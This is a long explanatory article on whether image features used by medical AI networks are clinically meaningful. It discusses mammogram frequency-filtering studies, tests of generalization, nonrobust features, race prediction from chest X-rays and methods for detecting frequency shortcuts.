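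A feature can be visible and close to a lesion without being clinically meaningful. Makino and colleagues cite a skin cancer program, approved in Europe as a medical device, that had learned to associate surgical ink markings on the skin with melanoma. Its false positive rate rose by 40% in an external test. The ink is visible and right beside the lesion, but it is there because a doctor was already suspicious. A chest drain is a similarly misleading cue for a collapsed lung. A meaningful feature also need not be close to the tumour, because a tumour can affect tissue some distance away, such as a lymph node.

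The remaining condition, a biological link, is necessary but too loose on its own, because ageing is biological too. One test is to compare women of the same age. Microcalcifications would still predict cancer among them, but arterial calcium would lose most of its predictive value if age was its only connection to cancer. Whether a feature is meaningful also depends on what the network is supposed to predict. Dense tissue helps to estimate a woman's risk of developing cancer, but it doesn't show where a tumour is.

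### "Radiologists ignore it, so it is suspect"

Whether a feature has to be visible to experts is harder to settle, because much of the suspicion of high frequencies depends on it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Removing the feature leaves radiologists' accuracy unchanged.
2. Radiologists therefore do not use it.
3. If it were a real sign of the disease, they would use it.
4. Removing it lowers the network's accuracy, so the network does use it.
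5. The network therefore relies on something that is not a real sign of the disease.

The blur study leaves room for doubt about whether blurring made no difference to the radiologists, and about whether the networks used fine detail or merely failed on unfamiliar images. Even if both points were settled, the argument would still depend on the claim that radiologists use all the real signs of disease.

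The best defence of that claim is that radiological signs are checked against outcomes. When a radiologist finds something suspicious, a pathologist examines a tissue sample. When the radiologist finds nothing, later exams show whether cancer appeared anyway. Over decades, signs that fail these checks drop out of use. Radiologists have also had good reason to look for new signs, so it would be surprising if they had all overlooked a strong predictor.

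However, these checks mainly support the converse claim, that the signs radiologists use are real. They are much weaker evidence of how many real signs radiologists have found. Suppose, hypothetically, that half the predictive features networks find are real signs, and that radiologists use 80% of the real ones and 10% of the others. Then 82% of the features radiologists ignore are not real signs, so the fact that they ignore a feature is good evidence that it isn't one. If they use only 30% of the real signs, the figure falls to 56%, barely above the 50% expected without consulting them.

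The list may be incomplete. Pathologists examine the tissue that a radiologist has chosen, so a sign elsewhere in the breast may never be checked under a microscope. Follow-up could reveal it only if somebody thought to look for it. Screening in North America also misses 20–30% of cancers, according to figures cited in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016). Radiologists miss some of those cancers by overlooking known signs, so the figure doesn't measure how many signs remain undiscovered.

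### What radiologists see in half a second

Radiologists often report that a mammogram can look bad before they have found anything wrong with it. To study this, Evans and colleagues showed mammograms for half a second, followed by a white outline of the breast, and asked viewers to rate how likely an abnormality was. The researchers call this first impression the gist.

They measured accuracy with $d'$, the index that physicists calculate from a lesion and its background. Here it comes from readers' answers:

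$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of abnormal cases that a reader calls abnormal, and $F$ is the share of normal cases that the reader calls abnormal. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reader with $H = 69\%$ and $F = 31\%$ has a $d'$ of about 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and a reader who guesses has a $d'$ of 0. A reader who calls more cases of both kinds abnormal raises both $H$ and $F$, so $d'$ may stay the same.

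In the filtering experiment, nine breast radiologists saw 120 pairs of mammograms, half of them abnormal, in three versions. Their $d'$ was 1.06 with the full image, 0.97 without the low frequencies (a later paper gives 0.96), and 0.26 without the high frequencies. A reader with a $d'$ of 0.26 and no bias towards either answer would call 55% of abnormal cases and 45% of normal ones abnormal. The drop from 1.06 to 0.97 could be chance, but with nine readers the true loss could also be as large as about 0.4.

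The test set makes this result more relevant to the blur study. Evans and colleagues left out calcifications, because a bright white spot would be too easy to find, and used subtle masses and architectural distortions averaging 18 mm across. These are the soft tissue lesions whose fine detail radiologists supposedly ignore.

When the radiologists clicked on the most likely location of the abnormality, they did no better than chance in any version. Other experiments in the paper suggest that the signal is spread through the breast. Fifteen radiologists, shown a single image at a time, distinguished the healthy breasts of women with cancer in the other breast from the breasts of healthy women with a $d'$ of 0.59. Eleven radiologists did the same with small patches that contained no lesion and covered about an eighth of the breast each, and reached 0.33 to 0.40. Eight independent signals of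 equal strength combine to $\sqrt{8}$ times the $d'$ of one, which gives 0.9 to 1.1 here, close to what the radiologists achieved with whole breasts.

Radiologists respond to something outside the boxes they draw, so a network's features are not suspect merely because they lie outside those boxes. However, nobody has shown that the networks use the same information that radiologists respond to there.

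The gist is also not necessarily biological just because experts perceive it. Evans and colleagues checked whether the radiologists were simply judging breast density, and found almost no correlation between density and abnormality ratings. But their methods describe no matching of cancer and normal cases by age or machine. In an earlier study by the same group, people without radiological training performed at chance, so the skill is learned, and a radiologist could learn to recognise an older woman's tissue as easily as a network could.

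### Mammograms from before the cancer

In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) tested whether filtering could strengthen the gist. Thirty-four radiologists, 16 in person and 18 online, saw each pair of mammograms for half a second and rated how certain they were that the woman had breast cancer or would soon develop it. Each set contained 60 normal cases, 20 obvious cancers, 20 subtle cancers and 20 priors, which were mammograms with no visible lesion from women who developed cancer two to three years later.

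Every radiologist saw the set unfiltered and with two of four high-pass filters. The cutoffs were in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark cycles that fit into one degree of the viewer's field of vision.

| Cutoff (cycles per degree) | Radiologists | Average $d'$, all types | Change on priors | Change on subtle cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 34 | 0.69 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 21 | 0.94 | +0.646 | None detected |
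| 1 | 15 | 0.39 | No improvement | No improvement |
| 1.5 | 13 | 0.67 | +0.499 | −0.453 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.28 | No improvement | No improvement |

The gains on priors are large. Earlier studies that Raat and Evans cite found a $d'$ of only 0.22 for such cases, or an AUC of 0.54 to 0.60. In the new study, the AUC for priors rose by 0.134 at the 0.5 cutoff and by 0.110 at 1.5. If these gains are real, mammograms contain a sign of future cancer that radiologists mostly miss in an ordinary image but can detect after filtering removes the broad shading. This would be direct evidence against the claim that radiologists already use every real sign.

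But accuracy changed oddly across cutoffs. It rose at 0.5 cycles per degree, fell at 1, recovered at 1.5 and fell again at 2, even though each filter removes everything the milder ones remove and more. Raat and Evans propose that the gist lies mainly between 0.5 and 1 and between 1.5 and 2 cycles per degree, with a mixture of signal and noise between those bands. That is possible, but the filters had gradual cutoffs, so neighbouring versions of an image shared much of their content.

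The result may simply reflect differences between the groups of radiologists. Different radiologists saw different filters, and only 13 saw the one at 1.5. The statistical model accounted for differences in the radiologists' overall skill, but not in how each responds to filtering. It also treated the mammograms as fixed, so the results might not carry over to other women. All the radiologists saw the same 20 priors. From a 50% detection rate, a gain of 0.646 means recognising about five more of them, with no more false alarms.

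The filtered images also differed from the unfiltered ones in brightness. Raat and Evans multiplied all but the darkest pixel values by 3.5 after filtering, then equalised the contrast of the filtered and unfiltered images. This made the fine detail easier to see, so the benefit might come from amplifying that detail rather than from removing the coarse shading. They acknowledge that this makes the results less informative about high frequencies in conventional mammograms. Testing a version with amplified fine detail and intact shading would have distinguished the two explanations.

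### Converting degrees to millimetres

Radiologists in these experiments did well on fine detail alone, whereas those in the blur study hardly missed it when judging soft tissue lesions. Before treating this as a contradiction, one has to put the filters on the same scale. A cutoff in cycles per degree describes the image on the viewer's retina. The corresponding period in the breast is

$$\text{period in mm} = \frac{\text{height of tissue shown, in mm}}{\text{height of image, in degrees} \times \text{cutoff}}$$

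Raat and Evans give the image height, 10 degrees, only for the online version of the later study, and they do not say how much tissue that height covered. Assuming it covered 240 mm, one degree corresponds to 24 mm, and the cutoffs from 0.5 to 2 cycles per degree correspond to periods from 48 down to 12 mm. At 180 mm, the range would be 36 to 9 mm. For the finest cutoff to reach 4 mm, the image would have to cover only 80 mm of tissue.

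The blur study tested periods from 0.17 to 4 mm, so the two bands barely overlap. Even its heaviest filter keeps about 95% of a wave with a 12 mm period and over 99% of one with a 48 mm period. "High-pass" filtering in Raat and Evans removes shading on the scale of whole masses, since a wave with a 12 mm period matches a mass 6 mm wide. A radiologist could benefit from losing that shading and still do no worse without detail finer than 4 mm.

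The 2016 experiment comes closer to the blur study. Its low-pass version kept frequencies below 2 cycles per degree, and its high-pass version kept those above 6. If the mammograms nearly filled the 17-inch screen, they were about 20 degrees high. With the same 240 mm of tissue, the cutoffs would then correspond to periods of 6 and 2 mm. If the mammograms were 10 degrees high, the periods would be 12 and 4 mm.

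On either assumption, the low-pass version lost far more than the blurred mammograms did. The heaviest filter in the blur study still keeps about 80% of a wave with a 6 mm period. The low-pass version lacked such waves, so a $d'$ of 0.26 is unsurprising. The high-pass version contained mostly the detail that the blur study removed, and radiologists reached a $d'$ of 0.97 with it.

So fine detail can be sufficient for a quick impression of a soft tissue lesion without being necessary for a careful reading. Both filtered versions in the 2016 study lacked the detail between the two cutoffs, but much of it survived the blur in the later study, and the radiologists may have used it in place of the finer detail they had lost. Their stable accuracy under blur is therefore poor evidence that they never use fine detail.

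### A signal that standard grading missed

In knee X-rays, a network seems to have found something that standard grading leaves out. Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and was based on white British patients. The grades match pain poorly. Many people with severe pain have low grades, and Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from something in the knee that the scale misses.

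*Assessing Pain Research*, a review of methods for studying pain, describes a network that predicted patients' pain from their X-rays 61% better than traditional measures. In absolute terms, the network's score explained 16% of the variation in reported pain, compared with 10% for radiologists' grades. Its developers trained it to predict those grades and other standard findings, but mainly to predict the pain that patients reported, so it could learn signs that the grades leave out. They developed it on X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others.

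In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it to 6.1. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%.

Networks can recognise patients' race from X-rays, so this one might have predicted more pain for Black patients on that basis. Race recognition might explain part of the 43%, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups. The developers then retrained it without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. Its score still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups.

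Other criticisms are harder to answer. The network left 84% of the variation in pain unexplained. All the X-rays came from one research project, and the developers could not say which features the network used. They inferred that the signal came from the knee by ruling out alternatives such as image artefacts, body weight and differences between hospitals. Pain is a symptom, not a disease, and some people with badly damaged joints feel little of it. Radiologists might also have done better than the grade if they had tried to predict pain directly, because a five-step scale doesn't record everything they can see.

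The case is still evidence that a sign can be real without already being part of expert practice, at least where that practice follows a fixed scale. It doesn't show that networks' unexplained features are usually real. *Assessing Pain Research* calls the result uncommon in machine learning, where the more typical risk is that a program preserves or increases existing disparities.

### A working definition

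A feature is clinically meaningful for a given diagnostic question if it predicts the answer because the disease produced it, or because it belongs to tissue in which the disease is more likely to develop. The prediction should hold among patients of similar age and background imaged in the same way. This definition includes only one of the four criteria, the biological link. The other three are evidence of that link, and each needs its own support.

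| Criterion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Radiologists have a name for it | A description that lets different readers identify the same finding, and studies comparing that finding with pathology or follow-up |
| It has a biological link to the disease | Tissue samples matched to the image, or a change in the feature as the disease develops; also an association that persists among similar patients on the same machine |
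| It lies at the lesion | A lesion outline confirmed by biopsy, and a larger effect from altering the feature there than from altering an equal area elsewhere |
| An expert can see it | Readers who do better with the feature than without it, with brightness and viewing conditions held constant; pointing to it is a separate and harder test |

A feature that lacks biological evidence is unexplained, but that doesn't make it spurious. Examples are the gist in the opposite breast and the high frequencies that networks seem to use for soft tissue lesions. If removing a feature doesn't measurably change radiologists' accuracy, that is a reason to investigate it. The reason is stronger when the test could have detected a loss in accuracy and nothing else in the image could have replaced what the filter removed.

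## What it means for an image feature to generalise

When nobody can explain a feature that a network uses, people who defend it often point out that it generalises: it still predicts the disease in images that the network has never seen. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues made this claim for the high frequencies of mammograms. How much such a claim is worth depends on which unseen images they are. The feature may keep predicting the label

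- on new images from the same source as the training images (the *same-source test*);
- on images that someone has degraded, for example with noise or compression (the *corruption test*);
- at other hospitals and on other scanners (the *new-hospital test*);
- after a change that breaks every link between the feature and the label except the disease itself (the *broken-link test*).

### One hospital and four features

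Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital X-rays the chests of 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without. Staff take a portable machine to patients who are too ill to stand, who include 80 of those with pneumonia and 30 of the others. Everyone else stands at a fixed machine. For a feature that is either present or absent,

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{share of diseased patients with it} - \text{share of healthy patients with it}\right)$$

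so anything that reveals the portable machine has an AUC of (1 + 0.8 − 0.3)/2, or 0.75.

Three features show that an image came from the portable X-ray machine: a faint grain, the word "portable" printed in the corner, and a heart that looks enlarged because it lies further from the detector. The infection, by contrast, causes a white patch in the lung. Such a patch appears in 80 of the patients with pneumonia and in 30 of the others, who have scars or fluid there.

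| Feature | Same source | Heavy compression | Another hospital | Every patient on one portable machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint grain | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Printed word | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heart that looks enlarged | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| White patch in the lung | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Compressing the images removes the grain, so grain can no longer predict pneumonia. The other hospital's machine prints no marks on its images, but staff there also use it for the sickest patients, so an enlarged heart on the image still predicts pneumonia. Heart size stops predicting pneumonia only when every patient is imaged with the same machine.

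The sharpness and contrast of a chest X-ray depend partly on the machine and its settings. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found that both differed between positive and negative COVID-19 cases in COVIDx, a public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had put together. A network that relied on sharpness would do well on new COVIDx images and could fail elsewhere. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that a shortcut can be present in both the internal and the external data, so an external test may not expose it.

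A feature can fail one test and pass another, so the tests are not successive levels, although the table makes them look that way. For example, a small microcalcification fails the corruption test under strong blur, because the blur removes it, but it can pass the broken-link test. It can also fail at a new hospital whose detector is too coarse to show it. Failing the blur or new-hospital test shows that a feature is fragile or hard to record, not that it is unrelated to the disease.

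### Useful, robust and nonrobust features

The idea that features people cannot interpret may still generalise owes much to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the feature is useful if

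$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

for some $\rho$ above zero. The feature then tends to be high in one class and low in the other. For bell-shaped values and classes of equal size, a $\rho$ of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ stands for the average over images from a source $\mathcal{D}$, so usefulness always belongs to a feature and a source together. Each of the four tests puts a different source in place of $\mathcal{D}$.

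A feature is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging change $\delta$ from a set of permitted changes $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\min_{\delta \,\in\, \Delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\,\Big] \ge \gamma$$

for some $\gamma$ above zero. A useful feature is nonrobust if this average falls below zero, so that the permitted changes can make it point to the wrong class.

A feature that averages the brightness of a 1,000-pixel patch and has a $\rho$ of 0.5 can be robust or nonrobust, depending on how much the patch's brightness varies between patients. The permitted changes alter each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, or about 1.6%. If the patch's brightness has a standard deviation across patients of 10% of the range, the worst change shifts the scaled feature by 0.16 and lowers $\rho$ to 0.34, so the feature is robust. If the standard deviation is only 2%, the same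 change shifts the feature by 0.78 and lowers $\rho$ to −0.28, so the feature is nonrobust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether nonrobust features are enough to recognise objects by building a training set whose labels all look wrong. For example, they might take a photograph of a dog, change its pixels imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". They chose the new labels at random, so the labels match the tiny changes but have no connection with what a person sees in the pictures.

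They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network with normal training. In a harsher version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. The visible features then pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still got 43.7% right.

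One objection is that the tiny changes may also push the visible features slightly towards the new label. Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage can produce only a small amount of accuracy. Leakage is also a weak explanation for the 43.7% accuracy, because in that version of the experiment it would have to outweigh visible features that point away from the new label.

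A more lasting objection is to the reverse inference, that a network that is easy to fool must use nonrobust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some changes that fool a network exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights.

When Ilyas and colleagues call nonrobust features "well-generalizing", they mean the features work on test photographs from the same dataset. Their experiments don't show whether the features work on photographs from other sources.

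### Nonrobust features in medical images

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) applies the mislabelling experiment to medical images and adds a corruption test. It uses five tasks from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST).

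For each task they

1. trained a network on the ordinary images;
2. took the training images that it classified correctly and picked a random target class for each;
3. changed the pixels in 100 small steps, never by more than 4/255 in total, to make the network choose the target class;
4. gave the image the target's label and trained a new network from scratch on the results;
5. tested the new network on unaltered images with their true labels.

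To a specialist, the new training set would look like the old one with the labels mixed up. The team did not start from networks pretrained on other pictures, which would have brought in features learned from those pictures.

The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, so that a common class can't dominate the result. Networks that had learned only nonrobust features reached 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. They also did clearly better than chance on the other three tasks.

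The team then tried the opposite, training networks to ignore nonrobust features. This is adversarial training: at each step, the procedure looks for the small change that would most disturb the network and penalises the network for responding to it. The quantity that the training minimises is

$$\ell\left(y, f(x)\right) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta^\star)\right)$$

where $\ell$ penalises wrong answers on the ordinary image, and KL measures how far the worst change $\delta^\star$ moves the network's predicted probabilities. The weight $\beta$, here 5, sets how much accuracy the training may give up for stability.

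Mouton and colleagues tested the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks on clean images and versions corrupted by noise, blur, altered contrast, compression and other defects. The figures for corrupted images are averages over all the defects.

| Task | Ordinary, clean | Adversarially trained, clean | Ordinary, corrupted | Adversarially trained, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
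| OctMNIST | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

On the retinal scans in OctMNIST, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on clean images and raised it by 33 on corrupted ones. The ordinary network scored 27.72% on the corrupted scans, barely better than guessing among four classes. Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points. Doubling the permitted change to 8/255 did not alter the overall pattern.

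Mouton and colleagues attribute the collapse in performance on corrupted images to nonrobust features. That is plausible, but adversarial training also exposes a network to altered pixels, and the ordinary networks had no comparable training. They acknowledge that training on corrupted images might narrow the gap. Tests that filter images without retraining the network have the same weakness.

PneumoniaMNIST is the exception, because the adversarially trained network was not the best on its corrupted images. The network that had learned only nonrobust features still performed well on them. On clean images, that network scored 81.62%, close to the adversarially trained network's 83.68%.

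The exception arises because an adversary can easily reverse some features that random noise barely disturbs. If an adversary brightens all 1,000 pixels of a patch by the same amount, the patch's average brightness rises by that amount too. Random noise brightens some pixels and darkens others, so it changes the average about 32 times less than it changes a single pixel.

The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, the corruptions were artificial, and all the networks had the same convolutional design. The 81.62% result comes from test images from the same source as the training images. No network was tested on images from an independent source, so nobody knows how well these features would work at another hospital. The experiment also did not examine what the features were, and they could include traces of the imaging machine as well as faint but real signs of disease.

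### Why nonrobust does not mean high-frequency

A pattern's robustness depends on how strong it is compared with the permitted change, while its spatial frequency depends on how closely its light and dark parts follow one another, so frequency alone does not determine whether a pattern is robust.

A bright microcalcification 0.2 mm wide is a high-frequency feature, but it can be robust to small pixel changes. If it is brighter than the surrounding tissue by 20% of the brightness range, changing each pixel by up to 1.6% of that range can reduce the contrast only to about 17%. The Gaussian filter with a cutoff of 1 cycle per millimetre would reduce the contrast to less than 4%.

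A feature can also be low in frequency but nonrobust. One scanner might make the left half of every image 1% brighter than the right, while another does the opposite. If the first scanner is used at a cancer clinic, its shading predicts cancer. This shading is about as low in frequency as a pattern can be, so a low-pass filter would not remove it. But it is nonrobust, because changing each pixel by 1.6% is enough to reverse it.

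Features that rely on fine detail are often also vulnerable to adversarial changes, because fine detail is usually weak, as it is in breast tissue. A feature based on a weak signal has to amplify it more to reach the same scale, which also amplifies an adversary's changes. This tendency comes from the images themselves and has exceptions, such as a strong speck or weak shading.

Even the highest spatial frequencies in PneumoniaMNIST images represent coarse anatomy. If an image is 32 pixels across and covers 200 to 400 mm of the chest, each pixel spans 6 to 12 mm, and the highest frequency the image can represent is 0.04 to 0.08 cycles per millimetre. Mouton and colleagues' nonrobust features for pneumonia therefore lie in the band that matches masses in a mammogram, far below the band of microcalcifications. Their study is good evidence that nonrobust features can predict a diagnosis, but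 it reveals almost nothing about fine anatomical detail.

### Predicting race from X-rays

Developers' strongest evidence for a network is usually that it passes the new-hospital test. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found a signal that passes this test easily but is not a sign of any disease. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social, political and legal category. Radiologists generally consider it impossible to identify a patient's race from an X-ray.

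The team used chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another reached AUCs from 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the racial group and the pair of hospitals. (The abstract gives the upper end for X-rays as 0.99, but that figure comes from a test within one collection.)

Obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the list of diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. The networks still reached 0.96 on the Boston images after the team clipped the brightest pixels to suppress bone.

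Gichoya and colleagues also retrained the networks on Boston images filtered with ideal filters. Performance stayed high under low-pass filtering until the circle of remaining frequencies was only about 10 cycles per image in diameter, and under high-pass filtering until the circle of removed frequencies was about 100 in diameter. By that point, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the high-pass filtered images were X-rays.

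On a 224-pixel image of an adult chest, a circle 100 across removes everything below about 0.12 to 0.14 cycles per millimetre. What remains is detail up to about 4 mm wide, which would count as fairly coarse in a mammogram. (A caption in the preprint calls the same number a radius, which would double these frequencies.)

The preprint *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reports results for narrower frequency bands. The ring between diameters 10 and 25 alone gave an AUC of 0.86 for distinguishing white patients from others, and the ring between 100 and 125 alone gave 0.84. With everything between 10 and 150 removed, the AUC was still 0.82. No single band is necessary, because the information is spread widely across the spectrum.

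The same signal transfers across a country but does much worse on the corruption test. The AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 when the team added noise to the test images, and to between 0.64 and 0.72 when it added blur.

Such a signal could pass for a sign of disease. Suppose a disease affects 30% of one racial group and 15% of another, equally large group, because of unequal living conditions or access to care. A network that detected only the patient's group would have an AUC of 0.61 for the disease. It would have the same AUC at every hospital with the same group sizes and disease rates, even though it used no sign of the disease itself. Within each group, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

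Whether diagnostic networks actually use race is a separate question. In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.86, so the network contained racial information. But Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite work by Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, which could not have learned a link between race and disease. On that evidence, single-disease networks use race little, if at all.

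*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* concludes that networks use demographic information as a shortcut, which leads to unequal performance between groups. Removing the shortcut made performance more equal on images from the training source, but the improvement did not carry over to other sources.

### How much of the signal comes from the way staff take the X-ray

Gichoya and colleagues argued that a signal that works at several hospitals is unlikely to come from local habits in taking X-rays. They added that in two of their collections all patients went through the same locations and procedures, "presumably" independently of race. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital also performed well. But many hospitals may share a habit, as with the portable machine.

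The main reply along these lines is Lotter's 2024 paper, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. Sutariya and Petersen report that it identified technical settings, such as the view position, as major contributors to the recognition of race. The view position is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the patient, usually back to front when the patient stands and front to back with a portable machine. If some groups are more often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, a network can use the view as a clue to race at any hospital with the same pattern. *RadDiff* (2026) describes how such factors make some groups' images look less abnormal, which leads networks to overlook their diseases.

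Other evidence suggests that the view cannot be the whole explanation. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that a network was less likely to predict that a patient was Black when the collarbones sat higher in the image. High collarbones are typical of front-to-back images, and the study's expert panel had expected such images to make the prediction more likely. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) asked whether the signal lies in the brightness values. Sutariya and Petersen report that race can be predicted from only the number of pixels at each shade of grey, which contains no information about shapes or spatial frequencies. These pixel counts could reflect exposure settings, the patient's body or both.

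*Deep Learning Discovery of Demographic Biomarkers in Echocardiography* (2022) found that networks could predict sex well from heart ultrasound but race only weakly, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.60 at one site. The researchers then assembled sets of patients in which race and sex were correlated, and concluded that a network can predict race from a single correlate, such as sex, without learning anything else about race.

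Sutariya and Petersen started from a diagnostic network built with several precautions. They used only frontal views and one image per patient, and they randomly altered the training images, which makes race harder to detect, according to *Drop the shortcuts*. A new final layer then predicted race with an AUC of 0.64 on Boston images and 0.62 on Stanford images. These values are far below the 0.80 to 0.86 in the preprint, but the patients, racial groups and test sets also differed, so the precautions may not explain the whole gap.

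Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race at Stanford from 0.623 to 0.593, but barely changed the AUC for diagnosis, which went from 0.742 to 0.738. On the Boston images, cropping made no difference to race prediction. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered the AUC for race at Stanford further, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis, to 0.696.

If view and exposure explain most of the signal, race recognition resembles the enlarged heart in the invented hospital. If anatomy explains most of it, the signal is a fact about the patient's body but, as in the first case, not a sign of pneumonia.

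### Which test supports which claim

| Test that the feature passes | Claim it supports | Claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | The feature carries information about the label in images from this source | Whether it would work anywhere else |
| A named corruption | The feature remains usable when images have this defect | Whether it would survive other defects, and why it predicts the label |
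| New hospitals | A network that uses it may keep its accuracy at places like those tested | Whether it is a sign of the disease |
| Every non-disease link broken | The feature predicts the disease because of the disease or the tissue it develops in | Whether a network uses it, and whether weaker equipment can record it |

Only the broken-link test supports the claim that a feature is clinically meaningful, because it measures what the definition requires, which is prediction among similar patients imaged in the same way. It is also the only test that researchers cannot carry out completely. They can match patients by age, race and machine, or assign patients to machines at random, but matching cannot remove a link that nobody has recorded. Testing at a new hospital is a useful approximation only to the extent that the suspected link is absent there. To test whether a network relies on the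 portable machine, for example, researchers need a hospital that uses the machine for healthy and sick patients alike.

For high frequencies in mammograms, the claim by Oleszkiewicz and colleagues rests on a same-source test, because all their exams came from one institution.

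## How to tell a frequency shortcut from a diagnostic cue

Testing a network on images from the same source as its training images can't expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works on both sets. Researchers therefore search for shortcuts directly. A frequency shortcut is a small set of spatial frequencies that lets a network recognise a class, although the link between those frequencies and the class may not hold in images from other sources. People can spot a printed word or a coloured patch by looking through the images, but they may not be able to see a frequency shortcut.

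### Frequencies that are enough on their own

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, searched for such frequencies in networks trained on photographs from ten ImageNet categories. For each category, they

1. removed one frequency at a time from the test photographs of that category and recorded how much the network's error grew;
2. ranked the frequencies by that growth and selected the top 5%;
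3. filtered the test photographs of all ten categories so that only the selected frequencies remained;
4. counted how often the network still chose the category, rightly or wrongly.

An 18-layer ResNet recognised 96% of the unfiltered zebra photographs. With only a selected 5% of the frequencies left, it still recognised 80% of them, but it also labelled 12% of the other photographs as zebras, up from 0.2%. For container ships, it recognised 54% after filtering and mislabelled 19% of the other photographs as container ships. It recognised few photographs from most other categories, including only 8% of the airliners and 2% of the oxen. Wang and colleagues count a category as having a frequency shortcut when its recognition rate and false-positive rate are both high after filtering, because the selected frequencies then lead the network to choose that category even when the photograph shows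 something else.

The data seem to matter more than the network's design. A transformer recognised 92% of container ships through a filter derived from a ResNet, a different type of network. In a separate experiment with artificial images, networks first learned whichever class had the most distinctive frequencies, even when those lay in the highest band.

High rates can also arise without any shortcut, because the network must choose one of ten classes even when the filter has made the photograph unrecognisable, and it may default to one of them. One ResNet, trained partly on repainted photographs, classified 98% of filtered Siamese cats correctly, but it also classified 55% of the other filtered photographs as Siamese cats. The main text reports no comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen frequencies, which would show how much of the high rate comes from the default.

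Ranking frequencies one at a time can also overlook those that matter only in combination. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) instead tested random combinations of large patches of the spectrum, kept the best ones and repeated the search within them using smaller patches. This took 198 hours for the full ImageNet collection, compared with an estimated 8,500 for ranking frequencies individually. Repeated searches for the aeroplane class on a smaller dataset found different frequencies that produced similar-looking stripes. The exact frequencies selected therefore mean little, because several other sets would work as well.

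### What the search would find in a mammogram

Both papers used photographs and artificial images. On a mammogram, the search could flag a real sign of disease as a shortcut, because it tests whether a few frequencies are enough for recognition, not why they predict the label. For example, stripes are a real feature of zebras, so using them is reasonable, but other things have stripes too. The network was 99.8% confident that a person in zebra-print clothes was a zebra, and only 2% confident that a horse was one.

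Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on drawings, toys and sculptures of related objects, with horses in place of zebras. The 18-layer ResNet labelled 3% of the horses as zebras, and the team counted the rest as failures to generalise. But it is not a mistake to leave a horse unlabelled as a zebra, so the clothes are better evidence of overreliance on stripes.

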